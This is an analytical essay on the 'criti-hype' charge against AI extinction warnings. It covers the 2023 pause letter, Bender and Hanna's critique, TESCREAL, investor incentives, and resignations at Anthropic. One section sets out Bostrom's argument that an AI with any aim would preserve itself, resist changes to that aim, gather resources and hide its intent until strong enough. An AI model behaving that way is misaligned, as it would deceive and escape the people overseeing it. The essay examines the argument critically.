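# Criti-hype and the shared premise of imminent transformative AI

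## What criti-hype means and what the charge against AI warnings claims

Criti-hype criticizes a technology while accepting its promoters' claims about how powerful it is. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term in 2021. Since about 2023, skeptics have applied it mostly to artificial intelligence, and above all to public warnings that AI could kill all or most people. They argue that such warnings work as advertising, because saying that a product could end the human race implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Some add that the people who warn of catastrophe and the people who promise abundance both believe that AI is about to change everything, and that the industry profits from both the warnings and the promises.

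The charge of criti-hype includes several claims, and the people who make it do not all hold the same ones. Part of the confusion is that the term's target has changed since Vinsel coined it.

### Vinsel's term

*You're Doing It Wrong* (Vinsel, 2021) starts by granting that more people than ever may be writing about technology's problems, and that this is mostly a good thing. Entrepreneurs, start-up press offices and other boosters announce that self-driving cars, genetic engineering, blockchain or "AI" will soon transform society. Vinsel objects to critics who accept this prediction but replace the promised benefits with dangers.

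Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* reproduces a long extract in which Vinsel is hardest on academics. Vinsel writes that since at least the 1990s, university researchers have won grants to study the social and moral side of one "emerging technology" after another, and that many ended up repeating and even enlarging what executives and engineers had promised. He defines criti-hype as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic feeds on hype by inferring the size of the danger from the size of the promise. The critic also feeds it, because readers who would discount a salesman's claim now hear it from someone with nothing to sell.

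Belshaw's own example is Meta. The writer Cory Doctorow mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps pitching to investors, meaning Meta's supposed power to make people buy things. A critic who warns the public that Meta can control minds is repeating the claim Zuckerberg makes to investors.

The same mistake can weaken a campaign for regulation. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, writes about "Impossible AI", systems sold for tasks that no system could do, such as reading criminality or sexual orientation from a face, and cautions advocates against criti-hype about them. Anyone who argues only about whether emotion recognition is fair or private, for example, concedes that it recognises emotions. The first draft of the EU's AI Act required companies to notify users about emotion recognition and protect their data, and campaigners objected that such rules could legitimise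 a practice with almost no scientific basis.

### Wishful worries

In 2019, David Brock, a historian of technology, had named something similar "wishful worries", which he defined as "problems that it would be nice to have". Examples include how people will fight boredom once biotechnology lets them live dramatically longer, and how they will protect their privacy in an age of telepathy.

The science journalist John Horgan took up the phrase in Scientific American's *Premature Freak-Outs about Techno-Enhancement* and described earlier cases in which worriers treated the hardest engineering as done. In 1993 the psychiatrist Peter Kramer feared that Prozac, by making people "better than well", might leave them less than fully human. Horgan answers that Prozac works no better than older antidepressants, which overall barely beat placebos. In 1998 the biologist Lee Silver warned that genetic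 enhancement could split humanity into a rich species and a natural one. More than two decades later, US regulators had approved nine gene therapies, mostly for rare physiological disorders. In 2003 a US bioethics council asked whether someone who downloaded a physics textbook into a brain chip would really know physics.

Brock contrasted these worries with what he called "actual agonies", including ecological collapse and growing inequality. Vinsel later made much the same complaint about his own field. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, which summarises an essay he wrote in 2024, describes researchers who publicly denounce technology's harms but then choose to study hyped inventions that hardly anyone uses yet.

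Horgan suspects, in an aside, that Elon Musk talks up the threat of superintelligent machines to market his own AI investments. Vinsel's definition of criti-hype does not include this accusation about motive. In another aside, Horgan concedes that ethical debate cannot always wait for proof that a technology will work, because by then it may be too late to curb it. By that reasoning, it may be reasonable to worry about something nobody has built yet if it could arrive before people have had time to prepare.

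### The parties and their vocabulary

Four overlapping groups argue over AI warnings. AI ethics critics are scholars and campaigners who focus on present harms, such as biased systems and exploited labour, and doubt claims about AI's future power. Pause advocates want companies to halt or slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, until someone can show it is safe. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, either for its benefits or to stay ahead of rivals. The companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people with differing views and issue both promises and warnings.

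Some people who now warn about AI once set out to help build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the best-known people warning of extinction, skipped high school and college as a teenager to help create smarter-than-human machines, according to Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*.

Three terms need fixing:

- Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.
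- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work.
- Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at almost all cognitive work.

People use the term "AGI" loosely. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), applies it to a system that exceeds human capacities in virtually any intellectual domain, which is close to what others mean by superintelligence. Seymour also describes the "intelligence explosion" that many expect to follow, a loop in which AI improves AI too quickly for people to contribute or even understand.

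Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while the other two are defined by their abilities, so they could arrive years apart. AI that was excellent at research but poor at much else might transform an economy without being AGI, and an AGI that businesses were slow to adopt might change little for some years.

### The letter, the reply and the statement of 2023

The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. By the time Daily Nous reprinted it in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, more than 1,100 people had signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk.

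The signers called on all laboratories to stop, immediately and for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The signers also asked for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to tell synthetic media from real. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the call did not extend to AI research in general or to products already on the market.

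Their argument relied on the idea that AI was becoming very powerful. They wrote that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and asked whether humanity should build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber, outsmart and replace it. They quoted OpenAI's own statement about AGI in support. They closed by promising a flourishing future, a long "AI summer", to a society that took its time. A reader familiar with Vinsel's essay could see much of this as criti-hype.

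The works cited in the letter include "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, criticized the letter in a March 31 statement, which Fox Business quotes in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and noted that they had proposed these themselves. But they said that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed the recommendations. DAIR's page summarizes their alternative.

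The *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, argues that the harms are real and present and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. It therefore argues that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

The four also objected to the letter's origins. Axbom (2023) quotes them calling the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a longtermist organisation, one that gives great moral weight to the far future, and connecting it with visions of "posthumans" colonising space. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying that the letter took questionable ideas as given and promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI". Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, at about €3.5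 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Mitchell's accusation concerns the backers of one nonprofit, so it is narrower than the claim that extinction warnings enrich AI companies.

Two months later, on May 30, 2023, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The signers included company leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. Some signers came from outside AI, and a contributor to the forum page *Statement on AI Extinction* was glad to see the philosopher David Chalmers, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the Taiwanese politician Audrey Tang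 among them. The statement gives no date, doesn't explain how extinction would happen and doesn't call for a pause.

Bender's response, which Goudarzi quotes, was harsher than the March reply. That reply had mainly complained of exaggeration, but Bender now also alleged a motive. She wrote that "AI bros" scream about a monster "to distract everyone from their practices", such as data theft and wasteful energy use.

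### From outside critics to companies

The meaning of criti-hype shifted in the same direction. In February 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended Vinsel's essay and explained the term as work that magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology. He was still using it in the old sense, about critics. Later that year, *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, an essay in Umbau, applied the term to the pause letter and to the news media that repeated its claims. Only some of the letter's signers worked in the industry, so this use falls halfway between the old sense and the new. The introduction to Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, an interview with Vinsel, goes further and describes talk of AI ruining everyone as what people tell you "when they're selling something".

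By autumn 2026 Anthropic had become the standard example of criti-hype. Seymour wrote his Jacobin essay after Jacob Coxon resigned from the company with a warning of extinction, and he says that an industry claiming its own product could wipe out humanity is exactly what criti-hype means. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) defines the term as hyperbolic self-criticism that promotes the power of technology. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls the practice "doom trolling".

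The critics Vinsel described were credulous, and perhaps glad of the grants. Credulity is a weaker explanation when the warning comes from a company, which knows its product better than its readers do. An insider has information that an outside critic lacks, which is a reason to trust the warning more, but also has a financial interest that the critic lacks, which is a reason to trust it less.

Skeptics also have to explain why a company would disparage its own product. Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious manufacturers exist. The comparison is funny because danger makes a truck worse and doesn't normally help sell it. An extinction warning can work as advertising only if the audience takes the danger as a sign of power it wants to own, which is how the skeptics read it.

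### Four claims

The charge against AI warnings divides into four claims, each of which can be true while others are false:

1. The inflation claim: the warnings overstate what AI can do, or will soon be able to do.
2. The benefit claim: the warnings help the AI industry, whether by attracting money, by winning it convenient rules or by drawing attention away from present harms.
3. The motive claim: people issue the warnings because of that benefit.
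4. The shared-premise claim: the warnings rest on the same belief as the accelerationists' promises, that transformative AI will probably arrive within a few years. This belief is the imminence premise.

Whether a claim about AI is exaggerated and whether it benefits the industry are separate questions. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Shreya Chowdhary, Justine Zhang and Green (2026) decline to judge whether hype is scientifically valid. They argue that hype is harmful because it helps the industry concentrate power and resources, spread AI quickly and escape democratic control. On that view, an accurate account of a very powerful technology could do the same damage. An exaggerated warning, meanwhile, might seriously hurt the industry by frightening customers and legislators. One can also distrust the companies without thinking the danger is invented. Garrison Lovely, in Jacobin's *Is There a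 Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), argues that AI poses existential risks and that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power. Even Jones, despite the mockery, counts rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure as a serious risk.

Calling a warning criti-hype assumes that it contains hype, so the label cannot serve as evidence that the warning is exaggerated. A claim of exaggeration also needs to specify the period it covers. The Umbau essayist dismissed the pause letter partly because ChatGPT was only a text generator. That argument concerned a 2023 product, so it cannot settle whether a warning about the systems of 2026 is exaggerated.

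The claim about motive goes further than the claim about benefit. An umbrella seller who forecasts rain stands to gain from the forecast, but may sincerely believe it and may be right. The motive claim could also hold where the benefit claim fails, if a company set out to impress investors and only alarmed them. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, states the motive in the title, which ends with the industry filling its pockets. Seymour is more careful than his own headline. He does not doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, a researcher who stayed at Anthropic and backed Coxon up, believe what they say, but he asks why a senior employee would make such a statement with the company's apparent approval. The motive claim therefore has two versions, one about the person who gives the warning and one about the employer who allows it, and evidence of a researcher's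 sincerity answers only the first.

The shared-premise claim does not accuse anyone of bad faith. The West Coast Stat Views blog post *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) states it with some scorn: techno-optimists are defined by their belief in the speed and size of the coming change, wonderful or catastrophic, "as long as it's big and soon", and their conflict with the doomsters is a sectarian one. Both groups could be right about the timing, and they could share the belief without relying on it if their arguments would also hold for a later date. How well the claim fits depends on the document. The pause letter's signers wrote that systems were already becoming human-competitive and demanded an immediate stop, so they plainly relied on something like the imminence premise. The people who signed the extinction statement two months later did not commit themselves to a date.

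## How a warning can repeat the promise it opposes

People who call a warning criti-hype usually mean that it makes a promoter's claim about AI's power more credible. In their account, a promoter says that AI will be enormously powerful and beneficial. A critic agrees that it will be enormously powerful but says the result will be terrible. The audience hears them agree only about how powerful AI will be, and takes that much as settled.

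The last step works only if the audience treats the critic as a second source for the claim. The audience is right to give the claim more weight if the critic worked it out separately, but mistaken if the critic got it from the promoter, because the claim then still has only one source.

### A promise and a warning from 2023

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) quotes its claim that AI can fix "scores of common causes of death", including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Andreessen concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called the resulting deaths a form of murder. That March, Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in Time magazine that if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally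 everyone on Earth will die". He wanted a worldwide halt with no end date.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan lists what the two men agree on. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will get very strange very quickly, that AI is one of the technologies that matter most to that future, and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. A newcomer who read both texts could easily conclude that experts had settled how powerful AI would be and were only arguing about whether to welcome it.

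The pair fits the sequence less well on a closer reading. Yudkowsky's warning came more than six months before Andreessen's promise, and Andreessen's line about deceleration sounds like a reply to people such as Yudkowsky. They also describe different capabilities. Andreessen's promise to prevent car crashes and friendly fire requires only better driving and targeting, while Yudkowsky is warning about a machine that can outwit its makers and kill everyone. In another essay that year, Andreessen dismissed the idea that AI would develop a mind of its own as superstition. Yudkowsky therefore makes the larger claim about the technology. This partly supports Vinsel's complaint about critics who enlarge what promoters have said, but it also means that Yudkowsky did more than reverse Andreessen's promise.

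Yudkowsky had once made the promise he later reversed. According to Konstantinou, he set out to build superintelligent machines that would replace people or merge with them, colonise the galaxy and fill the stars with "fun and wonder". He later changed his mind about whether such machines would be good for anyone, but not about how powerful they would be.

Sam Altman has put the promise and the warning into one sentence. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes him calling the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important "and hopeful, and scary" project in human history. Both claims come from him, so the warning gives the audience no independent support for the promise. If Altman gains credibility, it is because he sounds candid.

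### One story with two endings

The linguist Emily Bender, who co-signed the 2023 reply to the pause letter, and the sociologist Alex Hanna have made the best-known version of this argument. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) opens with a scene in the US Senate. In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began the eighth of his forums on AI by asking everyone for their p(doom) and p(hope), the probabilities they gave to catastrophe and to a good outcome. The guests included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, a co-founder of Anthropic, OpenAI's head of preparedness, civil rights groups and venture capitalists. Their estimates ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Schumer tweeted afterwards that AI offered "unimaginable potential" if managed properly and "both immediate and long-term risks" if not.

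Bender and Hanna call p(doom) an "imaginary metric" and suspect that it appeals to powerful people because it lets them imagine they are saving humanity. Schumer is an example of the audience in the sequence, and his tweet presents the promise and the danger as if each confirmed the other. But at least one person in the room gave a p(doom) of zero, and Schumer had already held seven forums because he thought AI was important. It is hard to tell whether hearing both sides changed his mind.

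In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says that doomers and boosters hold the same position "with just a different twist at the end". Both say that AI is a thing, that it is imminent and that it is inevitable, but doomers say it will kill us all and boosters say it will solve all our problems.

These three beliefs don't fit everyone equally well. Bender denies that AI is "a thing", meaning that the name covers unrelated technologies, from software that decides who gets social services to chatbots, and that people have used it since 1955 to attract money. That is a fair complaint about the word, but people who fear the most capable systems at a few companies can say which systems they mean. The belief that AI is inevitable fits pause advocates badly, since asking for a halt would be pointless if nobody could bring one about. It does fit people who build AI to get there before someone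 worse. Many people on both sides do hold the remaining belief, that transformative AI is imminent.

Bender also objects to "citations to the future", the habit of excusing what AI does badly now by pointing to what it will do later. She says nobody excuses a car's fuel consumption because a later model will use less. This is a good objection to a seller, since the buyer is paying for the car that exists, but it is weaker against a warning, which has to be about something that hasn't happened yet.

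A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, complains that the book describes AI as it was in 2020. Even if that is right, it does not refute the argument that doomers and boosters tell the same story, because two camps can tell the same story about a technology that works. They may also tell the same story because it is true. Engineers who want to build a dam and villagers who oppose it both say that the valley will flood, and the villagers are not promoting the dam by saying so.

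### Seymour on an AI's "goals"

Bender objects partly to the grammar people use, such as saying that AI "needs" lots of data when the people building a system are the ones who want it. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin, goes further and argues that the case that AI threatens extinction depends on a slip of this kind.

The case he attacks goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine can become very capable without acquiring decent aims, and training may leave it with an aim nobody intended. Almost any aim would give it reasons to keep itself running, stop people from changing the aim, improve its abilities and gather resources, because these all help it succeed. It would also have a reason to hide the aim until it was strong enough to act.

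Seymour replies that a large language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. It is a fixed function that runs afresh each time someone uses it. Researchers may call a regularity in its behaviour a goal because this helps them predict what it will do, an approach known as the "intentional stance". At that stage, "goal" only describes the behaviour. In Bostrom's argument, however, the goal becomes a real cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. Seymour thinks criti-hype exploits this shift from description to cause.

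Seymour is right that using the word "goal" for both doesn't get anyone from "engineers trained this system to predict text" to "this system will try to survive". Someone has to show that particular systems behave that way. But the danger doesn't depend on a machine's having an inner life. A chess program has no desire to keep its queen, yet a player who assumes that it does will predict its moves quite well. Similarly, a system that reliably steered towards some outcome in unfamiliar situations would tend to get round obstacles, including people. Seymour grants that the intentional stance may predict well in the circumstances that researchers have tested, but only experiments can show how far beyond them it holds.

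In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) raises the related objection that there is no reason to expect software to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument doesn't require this, because the machine he describes seeks power as a means to some other end, which could be trivial. Grba is more persuasive in objecting that Bostrom treats superintelligence as obviously possible and never explains how it would come about.

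### Shared ancestry

If opponents make the same assumptions, they may have picked them up in the same place. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued this in a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces. They had coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. It stands for seven overlapping movements:

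- transhumanism, which favours enhancing people with technology
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to settling space and to new kinds of minds
- singularitarianism, which expects people to create superhuman intelligence in the medium term
- rationalism, here meaning a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to look for ways of doing the most good
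- longtermism, with its concern for the far future

Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system for safety unless its makers have defined what it is for. Other writers see a religious pattern. For example, an essay on Just Tech compares fear of superintelligence with Gog and Magog, which in Jewish thought is the crisis that leads to messianic redemption.

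Brennan agrees that the common background exists and that outsiders need to know about it. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would mainly notice that both believed in voting and free speech, and outsiders see Silicon Valley's quarrels in a similar way. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Some effective altruists fear advanced AI and have no interest in enhancing people or settling the galaxy.

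Torres is also hard for the theory to explain. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if". So a person can reject the whole bundle and still be alarmed about technology and call for AI to be stopped.

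Where people got a belief affects how much weight their agreement deserves, though it doesn't show that the belief is false. If twenty people expect superhuman AI soon because they read the same books and went to the same meetings, their agreement counts for little more than one person's opinion. Someone who reached the same view from outside that circle would add more. Used this way, TESCREAL is a reason to look for independent evidence. Brennan reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that people who expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years worry about AI, that those who don't expect this worry more about climate change, and that "philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

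### Worried people and the leading laboratories

Critics often add that people who feared AI helped found or fund the companies now racing to build it. This is largely true, though more so of some companies than others.

DeepMind, founded in 2010, is the earliest case, though a mixed one. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that in 2011 its co-founder Shane Legg gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. In an interview that year, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on existential risk, was an early investor. But the founders presented DeepMind as a way to understand intelligence and then use it on other problems, so fear of AI was present but was not their stated reason for starting the company.

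Seymour writes that fear of AI helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought. He quotes Elon Musk, an early backer, as saying that AI "could render humanity extinct". In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and ten months later he helped to launch OpenAI. Not all the early backers shared this fear, however. Belsunces Gonçalves also lists Peter Thiel, an investor who opposes or at least distrusts regulation of AI.

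Dario Amodei, whom Seymour describes as close to effective altruism, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Tallinn led its first round of investment. Musk started another company, xAI, in 2023, the year he signed the pause letter.

People worried about AI therefore supplied much of the original motive and some of the first money. The largest sums came later, from other sources. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025.

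Seymour says that founders who fear AI use the risk itself to justify building it, because if conscientious people don't build it, less conscientious people will. This reasoning assumes that someone will build it in any case, so these founders do hold the belief in inevitability that Bender attributes to all doomers. In a passage that Eye quotes, Bender and Hanna remark that people "ostensibly concerned with the future of humanity" might be expected to fight for decarbonisation, but that we instead see a rush towards ever larger and more energy-hungry models. A pause advocate would also object to this rush, for different reasons.

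A warning can be sincere and still repeat the promise it opposes. The Prospect essay on AI's "warring visions" uses the term TESCREAL as critically as Gebru and Torres do, but it describes both doomers and accelerationists as sincere. Sincere warnings seem to have helped start the AI race, which is arguably a more serious charge than advertising it.

This history also weakens the claim in Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that extinction by AI is "a story imposed by the AI industry itself", because the story is older than the industry. Grba traces the idea of runaway AI to the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the 1940s, and to Jack Good, a wartime codebreaker who described an "intelligence explosion" two decades later. *AI Doomerism in 1879* points to an earlier example in George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. One character, Trost,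 promises that machines will free people from drudgery. Theophrastus fears that they will outdo people at labour and eventually at thinking, once someone invents "a machine for drawing the right conclusion". Both expect machines to take over human work but disagree about whether people will benefit, and there were no AI companies at the time to profit from either view.

The fear is older than the companies, so they did not invent it, though they may still have used it. Its age does not make it more likely to be true, because people had it long before they could have had much evidence for it.

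### Deep hype and a test from Habermas

Belsunces Gonçalves studies the combined effect of promises and warnings over many years. Unlike ordinary hype, which gathers around a product and often ends in disappointment, "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time. This makes it nearly impossible to check and lets it keep attracting money. Belsunces Gonçalves sorts the unknowns about AGI under nine headings, including what the term means, when the technology will arrive, how it will earn money and whether it threatens human survival. "Sociotechnical fictions" fill these gaps with imagined futures that pass for knowledge because they come from science and engineering. Stories of salvation and apocalypse together make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable, whether or not anyone can build it.

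Some of the forecasts that Belsunces Gonçalves collects are hard to prove wrong. In 2024, for example, Amodei said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later. Legg's forecast of an even chance by 2028 is easier to test because it names a year and a probability.

The study is less convincing about feasibility. Belsunces Gonçalves reports a strong controversy over whether AGI is feasible, but later assumes the answer by saying that AGI functions as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that talk of existential risk reinforces calls for unregulated progress, despite citing the article in which Yudkowsky called for a shutdown.

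Other critics borrow a test from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that anyone honestly trying to reach an understanding claims at once that their statement is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by the norms they share with the listener. Someone who fails on any of these may be manoeuvring rather than communicating. The test is useful here because it separates a warning's truth from the speaker's sincerity.

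These critics argue that the prospect of superintelligence rests on a confusion. They say thinking and understanding belong to a whole person living among others, so brain processes can't explain them and copying those processes can't reproduce them. That may be a good argument about consciousness, but it doesn't apply to the warning, which requires only that machines outperform people. Chess programs already beat grandmasters, though philosophers still disagree about whether the programs understand chess.

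The critics question whether the warnings are sincere by pointing to executives who would profit from AGI, but they admit that nobody can see into a speaker's mind and that some speakers surely mean what they say. They also question whether the warnings are right because, they say, the warnings depend on longtermism, a contested and rather Western philosophy. Some warnings do, but a person can object to the death of everyone now alive without a theory about future generations, and the one-sentence statement of May 2023 offered no such theory.

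### The objection from the left

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that critics of the industry spend too much effort challenging exaggeration. They agree that there is plenty of hype and that people should keep correcting false claims. But calling something hype is a technical claim that a tool can't do what its seller promises, and they think AI's worst political uses don't depend on whether the tool works as promised.

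Their examples include propaganda, which doesn't have to be accurate, and the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to find non-citizens whose speech the government dislikes and cancel their visas. Such a system will flag the wrong people, but Blix and Glimmer argue that if officials want to deport and silence more people, wrong flags serve them as well as right ones, because everyone starts to wonder who will be next. More accurate software or more modest marketing would not remove this problem.

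Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument about wages. The claim that AI can replace workers may sound like an advertisement to investors and corporate customers, but it sounds like a threat to workers. The software doesn't have to be as good as the people it replaces. IKEA furniture and fast fashion took over much of their markets because they were cheaper, though somewhat worse, and Blix and Glimmer expect AI to do the same in tutoring, therapy and programming.

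The wage argument does depend partly on hype, because a threat of replacement frightens only people who believe it. Workers who know that the software can't do their jobs are better placed to resist the threat. Blix and Glimmer would answer that an employer who will settle for worse work may replace them anyway.

Their objection also adds employees to the audience, which in the usual account of criti-hype consists of investors and senators. A well-meant warning that AI will soon do everyone's job can weaken employees' position in a pay negotiation as much as a promoter's boast can.

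## Whether extinction warnings raise money, and whether that is why they are made

A warning that frightens employees may also attract investors. Critics say that when people take the danger as a sign that the technology is powerful, investors want a share of it, businesses want to use it before their rivals do, and engineers want to work on it.

Brian Merchant made an early version of this argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), published the week of the pause letter. Sam Altman had recently called himself "a little bit scared" of the technology he was selling. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had said it would at some point be quite easy to do a great deal of harm with such models. Merchant thought these remarks were good for business. Some people would try ChatGPT because it sounded frightening, but he thought OpenAI was unlikely to get rich on $20-a-month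 subscriptions and was betting that corporations would buy its services to survive the coming upheaval. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers automated factories in the 1970s and 1980s largely because they feared missing out, whether or not the machines were very useful.

Noble's managers, though, feared their competitors, not the machines. His history helps explain why a company might buy AI after hearing that it will replace half the workforce, but not why anyone would buy it after hearing that it may kill everyone, unless they treat the extinction claim as a more exciting version of the claim about jobs.

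In Techdirt, Nirit Weiss-Blatt extends the argument to investors and recruits. She draws on Joseph Bernstein, who argued that people who raised the alarm about disinformation were helping Facebook sell advertising, because advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. She suggests that people who want to build superintelligence, or get rich from it, may likewise prefer a company that seems close to it. Marx similarly claims that tales of "rogue" AI agents escaping generate press and "impress potential investors".

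Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be honest and still sell the product. He thinks that people will let AI into every part of their lives only if they believe it is astonishingly good, and that a machine able to wipe out civilisation would presumably be good enough to answer their email. He calls the hand-wringing in Silicon Valley part of the sell, "intentional or not", so his argument covers the effect of the warnings and leaves the motive open.

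Serazio's own study of more than seventy AI commercials counts somewhat against his argument. The advertisers offered efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and invited viewers to let AI organise their book clubs or write their children's fan letters. Companies that pay to reach ordinary customers apparently prefer to present AI as familiar and domestic.

Investors are a more plausible audience for warnings of danger. Suppose an investor values a company at $1 trillion and then becomes convinced that there is a 10 percent chance its technology will kill everyone. The shares would be worthless in that case, so the investor should now value them at $900 billion. But the same warning might also persuade the investor that the technology is more powerful than it seemed, and that the company would be worth $1.2 trillion if everyone survives. The shares are then worth 0.9 × $1.2 trillion, or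 $1.08 trillion, which is more than before. On these assumptions, the warning increases the value of the shares if it raises the investor's estimate of what the company would be worth if everyone survives by more than about 11 percent. A warning that a truck may catch fire doesn't suggest that the truck is more capable, and survivors of a fire can sue. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a frightened government will ban the product, which could cost investors more than the risk of extinction does.

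*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) makes the boldest claim about how extinction warnings affect investment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime skeptic of the leading AI companies, writes that whenever "Doomers" scream that AI will kill us all, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He thinks a decade of such talk has made those companies richer and more powerful. He doesn't accuse the people who warn of planning this, and he sees good reason to believe that some of them are sincere. But investment in AI has risen so steeply that billions would have followed almost any event of the past few years. Marcus is right only if the money came faster after the warnings than it would have without them.

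### Coxon, Hubinger and the share sale

Marcus was responding to events at Anthropic that week. Jacob Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On September 8, 2026, he resigned and explained why in a series of posts on X. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said he was leaving the industry. He also wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

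As Stanciuc points out, Coxon's complaint was more specific than the summaries of it. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, who see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He did not call the work fake. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop such systems.

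Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied within a day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and notes that Amodei also published a plan to keep building. By September 13, Coxon's thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement of his resignation from OpenAI.

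All this happened while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people therefore saw Hubinger's post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or "a calculated dose of fear marketing" before a sale that could value the company at $2 trillion.

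The timing supports the marketing reading. So does Amodei's response, since chief executives rarely agree in public with someone who has just accused their company of gambling with people's lives. But the content would be strange marketing. Hubinger told prospective investors that Anthropic had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build, and Coxon told them that the company was behaving irresponsibly. Amodei's response also counts against the blunder reading, because an executive who thought Hubinger had embarrassed the company would hardly have endorsed the resignation that Hubinger was praising.

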